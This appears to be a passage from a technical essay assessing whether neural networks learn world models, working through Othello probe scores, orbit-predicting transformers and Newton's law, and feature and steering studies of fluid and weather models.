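The 2025 paper instead examines what a network learns most easily after its original training. Vafa and colleagues argue that if a network has a world model, its inductive bias should favour functions of the domain's states. For example, a network that has learned Othello should treat two sequences of moves that lead to the same board alike, even in a task it has never seen. Their inductive bias probe tests this by giving the network small tasks with random answers.

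For a domain with finitely many states, they randomly label each state 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 histories with these labels, then have it label other histories. They repeat this with 100 random labellings, starting from the original network each time. They measure whether the network gives the same label to histories with the same state and different labels to histories with different states. They don't measure accuracy, because a state the network hasn't seen has no correct label.

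Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that history $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the label that the network gives it after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two raw scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big).$$

R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them.

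One of their domains is a line of positions. A counter starts at position 1, and each move takes it left or right or leaves it where it is. The histories "right" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2, while "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to position 3. Suppose that a researcher fine-tunes a network four times, each time on other histories that end at these positions, and gets these labels:

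| Labels for positions 2 and 3 | right | right, stay | right, right | right, stay, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two pairs of histories lead to the same position, which gives eight comparisons over the four rows. The labels agree in six of them, so R-IB is 0.75. Four pairs lead to different positions, which gives 16 comparisons. The labels differ in four of them, so D-IB is 0.25. A network that tracked the position perfectly would score 1 on R-IB and 0.5 on D-IB, since two random labels differ half the time. A network that gave every history the same label would also score 1 on R-IB but 0 on D-IB, so both measures are necessary. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model, so the raw scores here are not comparable with them.

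The networks did well on lines with two positions, but their scores fell as the researchers added positions. With five positions, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.483 for R-IB and 0.677 for D-IB, although its top prediction was always a legal move. An LSTM, an older design, scored 0.782 and 0.921. It carries a running summary from one step to the next, which is well suited to tracking a position.

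For Othello, Vafa and colleagues compared networks trained on 20 million games with networks of the same design that had received only the fine-tuning:

| Design | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
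| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The RNN and the two Mamba models, like the LSTM, pass a summary from step to step. Training made all four more consistent across move histories that lead to the same board, but somewhat worse at telling different boards apart. The transformer became no more consistent and much worse at telling boards apart. After training on millions of Othello games, it was no more likely to base its predictions on the board in a new task.

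The transformer may still represent the board despite this result. With random labels, two boards that differ in a single square are no more likely to share a label than two boards with almost nothing in common. A network that represents the board square by square, as Othello-GPT does, will tend to give similar boards the same label, which lowers its D-IB. A person who knows Othello well would probably do the same if shown 100 boards with unexplained labels. The histories in this test were also all openings of at most ten moves, so many of the boards must have been similar.

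### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that their networks group boards by which moves are legal next. To test this, they compared pairs of different boards that have the same legal moves with pairs that don't. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the others. All five designs showed such a gap, both in Othello and on the line with five positions.

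They also fine-tuned networks to predict the board itself. When a predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often still matched those of the true board. The network seems to have recovered enough of the position to determine which moves are legal, as one would expect from training that rewards only predicting the next move.

However, boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways too, and the comparison doesn't control for this. On the line, for example, the counter can move in either direction from positions 2, 3 and 4, while positions 1 and 5 each rule out a different direction. Two different positions with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 steps for two with different legal moves. A network that simply confused neighbouring positions would therefore also show a gap. To separate the two explanations in Othello, researchers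 could compare pairs of boards that differ in the same number of squares. The reconstructed boards don't depend on the confounded comparison and are the better evidence for the grouping.

### Whether the tests bring out what the networks can do

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that such failures don't show that a model lacks a robust world model. A model may have abilities that a test doesn't elicit, for example because the prompt is unclear or the fine-tuning too short. Anyone who denies that a model has a robust world model should therefore either examine the model's internals or explain why the test brought out everything the model can do.

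The objection is most plausible for the 2024 paper's third experiment, which tested language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed where three people sat. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it passed the compression test only 21 per cent of the time. The researchers had to ask the model in words whether a further statement was possible, and a model could fail simply because it misinterpreted the question.

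The 2025 paper contains some evidence on both sides about the inductive bias probe. If the fine-tuning had been too short, more of it should have helped, but the transformer's Othello scores hardly changed with 500 steps instead of 100 (0.714 and 0.629). Using 500 examples instead of 100 raised its D-IB to 0.853 but lowered its R-IB to 0.578. Neither change made the transformer base its labels on the board.

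The same network did much better on ordinary questions about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to say which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer without the earlier training. The figures were 96.5 and 85.5 per cent when the question was whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half. Training on moves had therefore given the network information about the board that it could use for new tasks. Its poor scores with random labels must come at least partly from the kind of task, as *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations* would suggest. Vafa and colleagues stress instead that designs with better scores on the probe also tended to do better on these questions, with correlations ranging from about 0.46 to 0.97.

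If people use the elicitation reply too freely, no behaviour could count against a world model, so anyone who gives this reply should say in advance which test would reveal one. For the taxi model, a researcher could run the probe for the current intersection during a detour. If the probe still identified the right intersection while the model predicted a street that doesn't exist there, the model would have the information but fail to use it. If the probe failed too, there would be no information to elicit, at least in a form that the probe can decode.

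The reply is also weak when the test matches the task the network was trained on. After a detour, the championship network still has to predict the next move, as it did throughout training, and expert games contain only legal moves. An unclear prompt or too little fine-tuning can't explain why it starts to predict illegal ones. The probes' error rate of 9.4 per cent was an early hint of the problem. It amounts to about six wrong squares per board, compared with about one for the network trained on random games.

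## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction with and without Newton's law

In Othello, a network must represent one particular board to be right about the position. For orbits, physics has two correct ways to predict where a planet will be, and only one involves a force. A network could therefore represent real structure without representing the structure a physicist hoped to find.

### An ellipse or a force

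A follower of Kepler fits an ellipse, with the sun at one focus, to the planet's past positions. She finds the planet's place on the ellipse and moves the planet along it so that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. She needs enough past positions to fix the ellipse's size, shape and orientation, but she doesn't consider what forces act on the planet.

A follower of Newton works from the present. A sun of mass $M$ gives a planet at position $\vec r$ the acceleration

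$$\vec a = -GM\,\frac{\vec r}{|\vec r|^3},$$

which points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. To forecast the next position, he continues the straight line through the last two positions and then shifts the planet by $\Delta t^2\,\vec a$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between positions.

Suppose that $GM = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.2$, and that a planet on a circle of radius 1 around a sun at the origin has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one time step. If it continued in a straight line at the same speed, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). Newton's law gives an acceleration of (−1, 0) at (1, 0), which shifts the predicted position by $1 \times \Delta t^2 = 0.04$ towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199). This is correct to three decimals.

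The two methods agree as long as nothing disturbs the planet. If a spacecraft fires its engine, its old ellipse no longer predicts its path, but Newton's law still applies once the engine stops.

### Five formulas from one network

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, or 20 billion tokens. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next coordinate. Its predictions reached an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

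To test whether the network had also learned Newton's mechanics, they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force for 1 per cent of the observations. Its predictions for the rest were poor. For comparison, they built an oracle that receives the true masses, relative positions and velocities, and predicts the force from the two most similar labelled cases. The oracle did well, so the labelled examples were enough for a system given those quantities.

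They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches combinations of simple operations for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. After fine-tuning the network on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems, they drew five samples of its predictions for other systems, which they call galaxies, and searched for a formula in each. With $m_1$ for the planet's mass, $m_2$ for the star's and $r$ for the distance, the true law is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$. The program returned:

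| Sample | Formula for the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

From the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered the correct law all five times.

The table is good evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But the table is weak evidence that the network has five laws of its own, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for predictions that follow none. The second formula is hardly a law, since it gives practically the same force for all the simulated planets if $m_1$ is in solar masses. Those planets have at most a thousandth of the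 sun's mass.

Symbolic regression on a network's predictions also provides evidence only about its outputs. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) distinguish functional interpretation, which describes how a model's output depends on its input, from mechanistic interpretation, which explains the operations in between. Symbolic regression of this kind is functional, so it does not show what the network's activations contain.

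Another problem is that the planet's mass, $m_1$, has almost no effect on its orbit. The force on the planet is proportional to $m_1$, but its acceleration is not. The simulations also left out the pull between planets, and a planet hardly moves its star. A physicist who saw only the orbits therefore couldn't have worked out the force either, whereas the oracle received the mass.

But this doesn't explain the failure. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces separately for each planet, which removes the masses. In the test with formulas, they gave the network the force at two points of every new orbit, which it could have used to set the scale. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the mass ratio. That time the search returned $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which at least falls with distance but is still wrong. The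 inductive bias probe they used for Othello gave a poor result for orbits too.

A model can fail this kind of test even though it has learned the law, because it doesn't recognise that the law applies. In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at about ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor, although all three models can state Newton's law when asked.

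### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, reply that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment with a network of the same size, but left its weights alone and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 test sets outside the training range, they compared the predicted forces with the true ones:

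| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the network's activations | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

They blame the narrow data. All the labelled examples from our solar system have the same star, so the network could lower its loss without keeping everything it had learned. After fine-tuning, a planet's speed and distance from its star were harder to decode from the neurons that had changed most, but the star's mass was not.

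This account is plausible for the solar system test but not for the five formulas, for which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of systems whose stars had between half and five times the sun's mass. An average error of 24.5 per cent is also far from Newton's law. When Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on their probe's output, they got a term in $1/r^2$, but they had to add a leftover function of the distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law, the masses instead multiply $1/r^2$.

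The two results are compatible in any case. A probe can recover the force fairly well from information in a network, even if the network doesn't build on that information when it learns a new task from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues made a claim only about what the network builds on when it learns a new task.

### Fewer bins and shorter memories

*From Kepler to Newton* traces part of the failure to the bins. Each bin was about 0.014 astronomical units (some two million kilometres) wide and started training with its own random list of 768 numbers, so the lists for neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than those for distant ones. Training only partly fixed this. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained lists in Vafa and colleagues' network with an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

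In smaller experiments with sine waves, the researchers found that the unexplained share of the variance roughly followed

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Halving the number of bins cuts the unexplained share by about 60 per cent, and doubling the data cuts it by about 55 per cent.

They call the poor map a deal breaker, because a network needs accurate distances to compute a force. That seems too strong. The probe examined only the lists the network starts with, and the network's nearly perfect forecasts show that its later layers handle positions much better than an $R^2$ of 0.86 suggests. Internò and colleagues also found the force easiest to decode in a late layer. The bins probably made Newton's law harder to learn, but they didn't make it impossible.

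The researchers then gave new networks the coordinates as plain numbers. At first, small errors built up from one prediction to the next until planets fell into the sun or flew off. Adding noise to the past positions during training taught the networks to correct these errors, and they outperformed the best networks with bins for every amount of data. These experiments used a simpler setup, with one planet, one star with $GM = 1$, and a position every 0.2 units of time.

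With plain coordinates, what a probe could decode depended on how many past positions the network saw. The researchers probed for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, namely its two axes and a vector that points to the planet's closest approach and whose length gives the eccentricity. The approximate $R^2$ values, each from the best layer, were:

| Positions visible | Force | Ellipse parameters |
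|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The scores changed gradually between these lengths. The researchers conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian world model and a long context produces a Keplerian one.

The networks with longer contexts also predicted better. The researchers attribute this to noise, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. If each coordinate is off by 0.1, the noise level that worked well in their training, two positions 0.2 time units apart give a velocity that is off by about 0.7 in each direction. That is a large error for a planet on a circle of radius 1, which moves at a speed of 1. Using a hundred positions averages out much of it. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour fitting an ellipse, and the researchers got their Newtonian network by withholding earlier positions that would have improved its forecasts.

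Two positions are also enough only because the star never changes. The same two positions lead to a different third one around a heavier star, so when the star's mass varies, a network needs a third position, or another planet, to infer how strongly the star pulls. The star's mass varied in Vafa and colleagues' data, so two positions would not have been enough there.

### What a probe for force measures

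An $R^2$ of 0.999 for the force may be weaker evidence that the network computes forces than it seems, because accurate prediction may by itself make the force linearly decodable. None of these papers makes this argument, although Internò and colleagues come close. They derive a bound implying that, under certain conditions, a network that predicts the next state accurately must have activations from which a linear probe can recover how the state changes.

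Counting time in steps of length $\Delta t$, and writing $\vec v$ for the velocity, we can expand the next and the previous position around the current one:

$$\vec r(t+1) = \vec r(t) + \Delta t\,\vec v + \tfrac12\Delta t^2\,\vec a + \dots$$

$$\vec r(t-1) = \vec r(t) - \Delta t\,\vec v + \tfrac12\Delta t^2\,\vec a - \dots$$

If we add the two lines, the velocity cancels, which leaves

$$\vec r(t+1) - 2\vec r(t) + \vec r(t-1) \approx \Delta t^2\,\vec a.$$

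For the planet on the circle, the horizontal positions are 0.98007, 1 and 0.98007. The left side is −0.03987, and dividing by 0.04 gives −0.997, compared with a true acceleration of −1.

For a planet of mass 1, the acceleration equals the force. A network that outputs plain coordinates normally computes them as a weighted sum of its last activations, so a linear probe can read the predicted $\vec r(t+1)$ from those activations. If the activations also retain the two input positions, the probe can combine all three positions with the weights 1, −2 and 1 to get both components of the force. This works for any accurate network that retains its two inputs, even one that has stored the answers.

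The same argument suggests another reason why the long-context network scored lower. A network given only two positions has to bring the previous one into its current activations, but a network given a hundred may keep a blend of many positions instead, so the probe would no longer have all three terms. The drop from 0.999 to 0.9 could reflect what input information the network retains rather than whether it computes a force.

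A probe on the raw coordinates would help show how much the network contributes. For circular orbits with radii spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, a linear probe given only the current position can predict the components of the force with an $R^2$ of just 0.28, because the force weakens with distance while the coordinates grow. Given three successive true positions, the probe scores above 0.999 without any network. Internò and colleagues' raw-input probe scored poorly, but a fair comparison with a network that predicts the next position would give the probe that position too.

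However, this argument only holds if the planet doesn't turn much in one step. On the tightest orbit in the data of *From Kepler to Newton*, the force at the closest approach is 100, but the three positions give only about 19. The researchers could also decode the total strength of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of positions either. Something inside the two-position network must therefore depend on distance in a nonlinear way. This is expected, since the star's pull is the only nonlinear part of Newton's update. The Newtonian reading may well be right, but the high score for the force components adds little to what the accurate forecasts already showed.

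An intervention could provide more evidence. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained networks to predict the next state of several physical systems and looked for directions that encode quantities such as energy. They then replaced the value along such a direction with the value from another state and measured whether the next prediction changed in line with it. A correlation of 1 means it did, and one near 0 means the swap had no such effect.

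In a network that predicted Kepler orbits, the energy was decodable with an $R^2$ of 0.80, but the correlation after a swap was −0.02. For angular momentum in a similar system, the figures were 0.99 and 0.02. These results bear directly on the Keplerian reading, because the energy of an orbiting planet, per unit of mass, is

$$E = -\frac{GM}{2a},$$

where $a$ is half the long axis of the ellipse. Around a given star, the energy and the size of the ellipse are the same information. A network can evidently carry that information without using it for its next prediction. The case isn't quite parallel, since a network that receives the planet's full state has no need for an ellipse, whereas one that sees a hundred noisy positions might.

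Even a successful swap of the force could be misleading. Liao and Cao warn that if a quantity is a linear function of the output, changing it moves the prediction for algebraic reasons alone. The force is close to a linear combination of the predicted position and the two before it, so if those two stay fixed, changing the force has to move the prediction. A better experiment would change only the distance from the star, in an early layer. If the researcher changes it from 1 to 2, the shift towards the star should fall from 0.04 to 0.01, while the straight-line part of the prediction stays the same.

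### Three ways to predict a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, proposed criteria for saying that a network uses a particular method. They look at the method's intermediate, a quantity that it computes on the way from input to output:

1. The activations encode the intermediate.
2. Networks that encode it better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains nearly all the variance in some of the activations.
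4. Changing the intermediate in the activations changes the output as the method predicts.

They describe the first two as correlational evidence, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence. The fourth is hard to meet. When they first tried the criteria, on networks that had to infer $w$ from examples of $y = wx$, the intervention fully succeeded in only 4 of 25 networks.

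Their main subject was a weight on a spring, which obeys $\ddot x = -\omega^2x$ if there is no friction. They trained 25 small transformers to predict its next position and velocity, with a different frequency $\omega$ and time step in each series. One candidate method combines the rates of change at several past moments (linear multistep), and another adds successively smaller corrections to the current state (Taylor expansion). The third, the matrix exponential, gets the exact answer by multiplying the current state by one matrix:

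$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{n+1}\\ v_{n+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega\Delta t & \frac1\omega\sin\omega\Delta t\\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_n\\ v_n\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix exponential did best on every criterion:

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoding ($R^2$) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
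| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Most variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks where the intervention beat guessing | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

For the last row, the researchers replaced a network's activations with ones rebuilt from the intermediate alone. They also rebuilt the activations for a different time step or frequency, and the predictions followed the new value best when the intermediate was the matrix exponential.

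The intermediates of all three methods were decodable, so a researcher who had tested only the Taylor expansion might have concluded that the networks used it. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. The other two methods' intermediates were about as decodable from these as from the real networks, which suggests that they are by-products. One could run the same test for orbits by building activations from only positions and ellipse parameters, then checking how well a probe decodes the force.

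Even here a rival remains. The position of a frictionless spring also satisfies

$$x_{n+1} = 2\cos(\omega\Delta t)\,x_n - x_{n-1}$$

exactly, and the coefficient is twice the top left entry of the matrix. A network that used this rule to predict positions would encode that entry too, and changing it would shift the predicted position in a predictable way. The rule isn't among the three candidates, although Kantamneni and colleagues accept that other methods may work alongside the matrix exponential.

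With friction, the evidence was much weaker. The matrix exponential explained at most 16 per cent of the variance in the activations, and all three methods together explained less than a quarter. The networks may use a method that nobody proposed. Yet networks trained only on springs that swing back and forth before stopping could also predict springs with so much friction that they never swing. The textbook solutions for the two cases look different, but both follow from the same equation of motion. The networks had apparently learned something general that the criteria did not identify.

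### What a Keplerian network could understand

*From Kepler to Newton* describes its long-context networks as curve-fitters that effectively memorise the training distribution, and reserves scientific understanding for models that find the governing mechanism. Describing the networks as memorising seems unfair. A network that fits an ellipse to the path of a planet it has never seen computes its answer rather than looking it up, as does the program that counts the days. If it really uses the ellipse, it holds a compact structure that connects every past position with every future one.

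An ellipse describes a planet's orbit without giving its cause. On Grimm's account, understanding requires a grasp of how things could have been. An ellipse can be used to work out where the planet would be if its orbit were longer or rounder, but not what would happen if the star were twice as heavy or a second star passed nearby. The long-context network could therefore understand the shapes of undisturbed orbits around one star without understanding gravity.

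The case that the two-position network understands gravity is stronger, but so far it covers only the kind of orbit on which the network was trained. A comet would be a good test. With $GM = 1$, anything that passes the star at a distance of 1 with a speed above 1.41 never returns, so the Keplerian network would have no ellipse to fit. The fastest planet in the training data moves at about 1.22 at that distance. The star pulls equally hard on a comet and on a planet of the same mass in the same place, so a network that computes the force from the position alone should predict the comet's next position correctly even at a speed of 1.5. If the two-position network has only learned which third position tends to follow two typical ones, it will probably bend the predicted path by the wrong amount.

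## Fluid and weather models: do internal features match the physics?

Newton's law gave researchers something definite to look for in the orbit networks, and the equations of motion for fluids and the atmosphere do the same for much larger models. These equations imply that some quantities stay constant or can only fall, and every quantity has units. People can disagree about whether a film review is positive, but the amount of swirling in a fluid follows from its velocity at each point, so a researcher can work out in advance how a feature for swirling should behave.

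This outside standard covers only known physics. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that interpretability in the physical sciences means understanding a mechanism. Because such understanding seems to require prior knowledge, they question whether a discovery can be both novel and interpretable. A network may also predict correctly in a way no textbook describes, so it may have learned some physics even if its internal features don't match textbook quantities.

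### Searching a fluid model for swirling

Walrus, from Polymathic AI, is a transformer with 1.3 billion weights that predicts the next state of simulated fluids, plasmas and other physical systems. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle of its 40 blocks and got 22,528 features. They tested it on shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and the boundaries between them can roll up into vortices. A dye makes the motion visible.

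To search the features, they used enstrophy, a measure of the total swirling in a fluid. The vorticity $\omega$ is the local rate of spin, and the enstrophy adds up its square over the whole area:

$$\mathcal{E} = \int \omega^2\,dx.$$

For one reference simulation, they summed each feature's activations over the whole area at every time step, then calculated the rank correlation between this total and the enstrophy. Rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so it is 1 if ranking the time steps by total activation gives the same order as ranking them by enstrophy.

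The best feature had a correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. When Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values among the time steps 100 times, 99 per cent of the resulting correlations were below 0.30. The best feature was well above that threshold, but about 10 per cent of all features also exceeded it (one figure caption gives 6 per cent). Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that correlation with a single physical quantity isn't enough to identify the features that matter.

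The features also had no stable roles. At time step 15, ten top-ranked features were active in very similar places in two simulations, but the resemblance disappeared by the later steps. In a third simulation, even the top features formed no coherent pattern. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't tell whether this comes from Walrus itself, the autoencoder or the choice to study a single layer.

### Why shuffling time steps is a weak test

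Shuffling is a poor null model for quantities that change slowly, which might explain why so many features pass. This explanation goes beyond what Rosenfeld and Sonnewald argue.

A shuffle test can make two unrelated quantities look related if both change steadily over time. Suppose a researcher measures the enstrophy of a fluid at six time steps and gets 60, 48, 40, 34, 30 and 27, while a cup of tea on her desk cools from 80 degrees to 71, 64, 58, 53 and 49. The rank correlation between the two is 1. Only one of the 720 possible orders of the enstrophy values gives that result, so a random order would match the tea this well with a probability of about 0.001. This probability is misleading because shuffling destroys the steady decline that the two series share. A fairer test would compare the enstrophy with other quantities that steadily rise or fall. If half of those fall, half will have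 a rank correlation of 1 with the enstrophy.

For this kind of flow the problem is worse, because the equations allow the enstrophy only to fall. In two dimensions, with nothing stirring the fluid,

$$\frac{d\mathcal{E}}{dt} = -2\nu\int |\nabla\omega|^2\,dx,$$

where $\nu$ is the viscosity, and the right side is never positive. Within one simulation, the order of the enstrophy values is therefore just the order of the time steps in reverse. A rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy then means only that the feature's total activation tends to fall as the simulation goes on. A feature that responds to sharp edges in the dye might do the same, since the dye gradually mixes.

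The paper's second ranking, apparently against the rate at which enstrophy changes, gave a much weaker result, with a best correlation of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.48. In a ranking across all simulations, the best correlation was 0.88. If that figure pools the runs, elapsed time can't be the whole explanation, because some simulations contain more swirling than others from the start.

A better test would compare simulations at the same time step, such as step 40, and check whether those with more enstrophy also have higher activations. Another test could use the dye, which the fluid carries but which has no effect on the fluid. Two simulations that differ only in how fast the dye spreads have the same enstrophy throughout, so a feature for swirling should have the same activations in both.

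### Adding and removing vortices

In *Physics Steering* (2025), Fear, McCabe and colleagues had already intervened on the same model, Walrus. They averaged the activations of its last block over shear flows with vortices, subtracted the average over smooth flows, and used the difference as a steering direction.

Subtracting the direction turned a flow with two large vortices into a smooth one, and adding it to a smooth flow produced vortices. The subtraction alone would be weak evidence, because Walrus predicts the change from one step to the next, and any edit that pushed the predicted changes towards zero would leave the smooth starting state in place. Such an edit couldn't produce vortices in a smooth flow.

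The result could also be superficial in another way. The direction had separate values for each location, so adding it just before the output might copy an average picture of a vortex onto the forecast. Fear and colleagues also tried a version averaged over all locations, which contains no such picture. It still produced a vortex, though a smaller and less well-formed one, even at a higher strength. In other systems, the averaged version strengthened convection in a heated fluid, added rotation along the shock fronts in a gas, and turned drifting spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction with no fluid motion. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have an abstract representation of rotation.

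The researchers judged these results by eye and left open whether the steered flows are physically realistic. At high strengths, the velocity and pressure fields became badly distorted. The equations could help test realism too. In the shear-flow simulations the fluid can't be compressed, so as much must flow into any small region as flows out. Researchers can check this rule directly from the predicted velocities, and a picture of a vortex pasted onto the output would probably violate it.

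Another of their experiments seems to fail such a check. Fear and colleagues made a direction for diffusion by comparing simulations with the same viscosity but different rates of dye spreading. Adding it blurred the dye, as expected, but also smoothed the velocity and enlarged the regions of low pressure. They count the smoother gradients as an encouraging sign, but in the actual equations the dye's rate of spreading doesn't affect velocity or pressure. The direction therefore doesn't isolate the diffusion of the dye. It may have picked up some other difference between the groups of simulations, or Walrus may represent a general blurriness that covers both dye and flow.

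The steering results show that Walrus's activations contain directions that influence swirling, which the correlations with enstrophy could not show. These results don't conflict with the finding that features were unstable, since the two studies examined different blocks and a single direction can combine many features. Testing premise 3 also requires an ablation, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. If Walrus relies on the vortex direction, removing it should make forecasts of swirling flows worse while forecasts of smooth flows stay accurate.

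### Disturbing an artificial atmosphere

Researchers have also begun to look for physical features in weather networks. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on GraphCast, and *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) compared such features with properties of cyclones. The 4,096 features at each of 16 layers give 65,536 candidates, so chance matches are a concern here too.

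Other researchers test weather networks without looking inside them. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, asked whether Pangu-Weather had learned how the atmosphere moves or only patterns that keep the forecast error small. They started from an average atmosphere $\bar x$, which is smoother than any real day in the training data, and made each step as follows:

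$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \big[N(\bar x) - \bar x\big] + q.$$

$N$ is the network's forecast. The bracketed term is the change the network would make to the undisturbed average atmosphere. Subtracting it keeps that atmosphere constant, so any change comes from a disturbance the researchers add, either at the start or as steady heating $q$.

Hakim and Masanam found that disturbances in the forecast spread outwards from where they began. Nothing in training prevents a disturbance over the Pacific from changing the forecast for Europe at once, and they had expected it to. Steady heating in the tropics produced the wave patterns that theory predicts, and a disturbance in the winter jet stream over the North Pacific grew into realistic storms.

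The hardest test changed only the height of one pressure surface, lowering it by 100 metres at the centre of the disturbance, and left the wind unchanged. This state rarely occurs outside the tropics, where wind and pressure are normally in balance. After one hour, the network predicted wind of about 5 metres per second towards the low. After three hours the wind had doubled in speed and turned clockwise, and after six it blew nearly parallel to the height contours. The low had meanwhile filled from −100 to −58 metres. The Earth's rotation should turn the wind in this way, and near the equator, where that effect is weaker, the network's wind turned more slowly.

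In the last test, weak areas of low pressure grew into hurricanes only if they were at least about 5 hectopascals (hPa) deep. When the researchers set the humidity to zero, a low that would otherwise have grown rapidly weakened instead. This test is weaker evidence than the wind test, because a network could pass it just by associating dry air with weak storms.

The agreement is qualitative, and Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. Still, a network that only matched the current map to similar maps in its training data would be unlikely to pass the wind test. Passing makes it more likely that the network represents how pressure, wind and rotation are related, but doesn't show what form that representation takes. Many local rules together could produce the same response, as they produce the board representation in Othello-GPT.

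### Storms stronger than any in training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a network can extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. They trained 25 copies of the FourCastNet network, five on each of five versions of the 1979 to 2015 weather record. One version was complete. Another left out all times when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed roughly the Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. A third was as short as the second but kept the strong storms, and the last two each left out strong storms in only one ocean.

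The test cases were 20 Category 5 storms with pressures below 970 hPa. Networks trained on the complete record or on the shortened record with strong storms forecast them fairly well. The networks trained without strong storms barely predicted pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast began after a storm had already passed 988 hPa, they predicted that the storm would weaken. They forecast global weather about as accurately as the other networks, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem.

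The failure is only moderate evidence that these networks lack a rule for how storms intensify that extends beyond familiar pressures, because the way Sun and colleagues removed the data could have contributed to it. They also had to delete the 12 hours before each pressure below 988 hPa. This removed a storm at 992 hPa if it was about to strengthen past the threshold, but kept it if it was about to stall. A network that learned this record perfectly would predict that storms stall near 988 hPa, even if it had captured much of what drives them.

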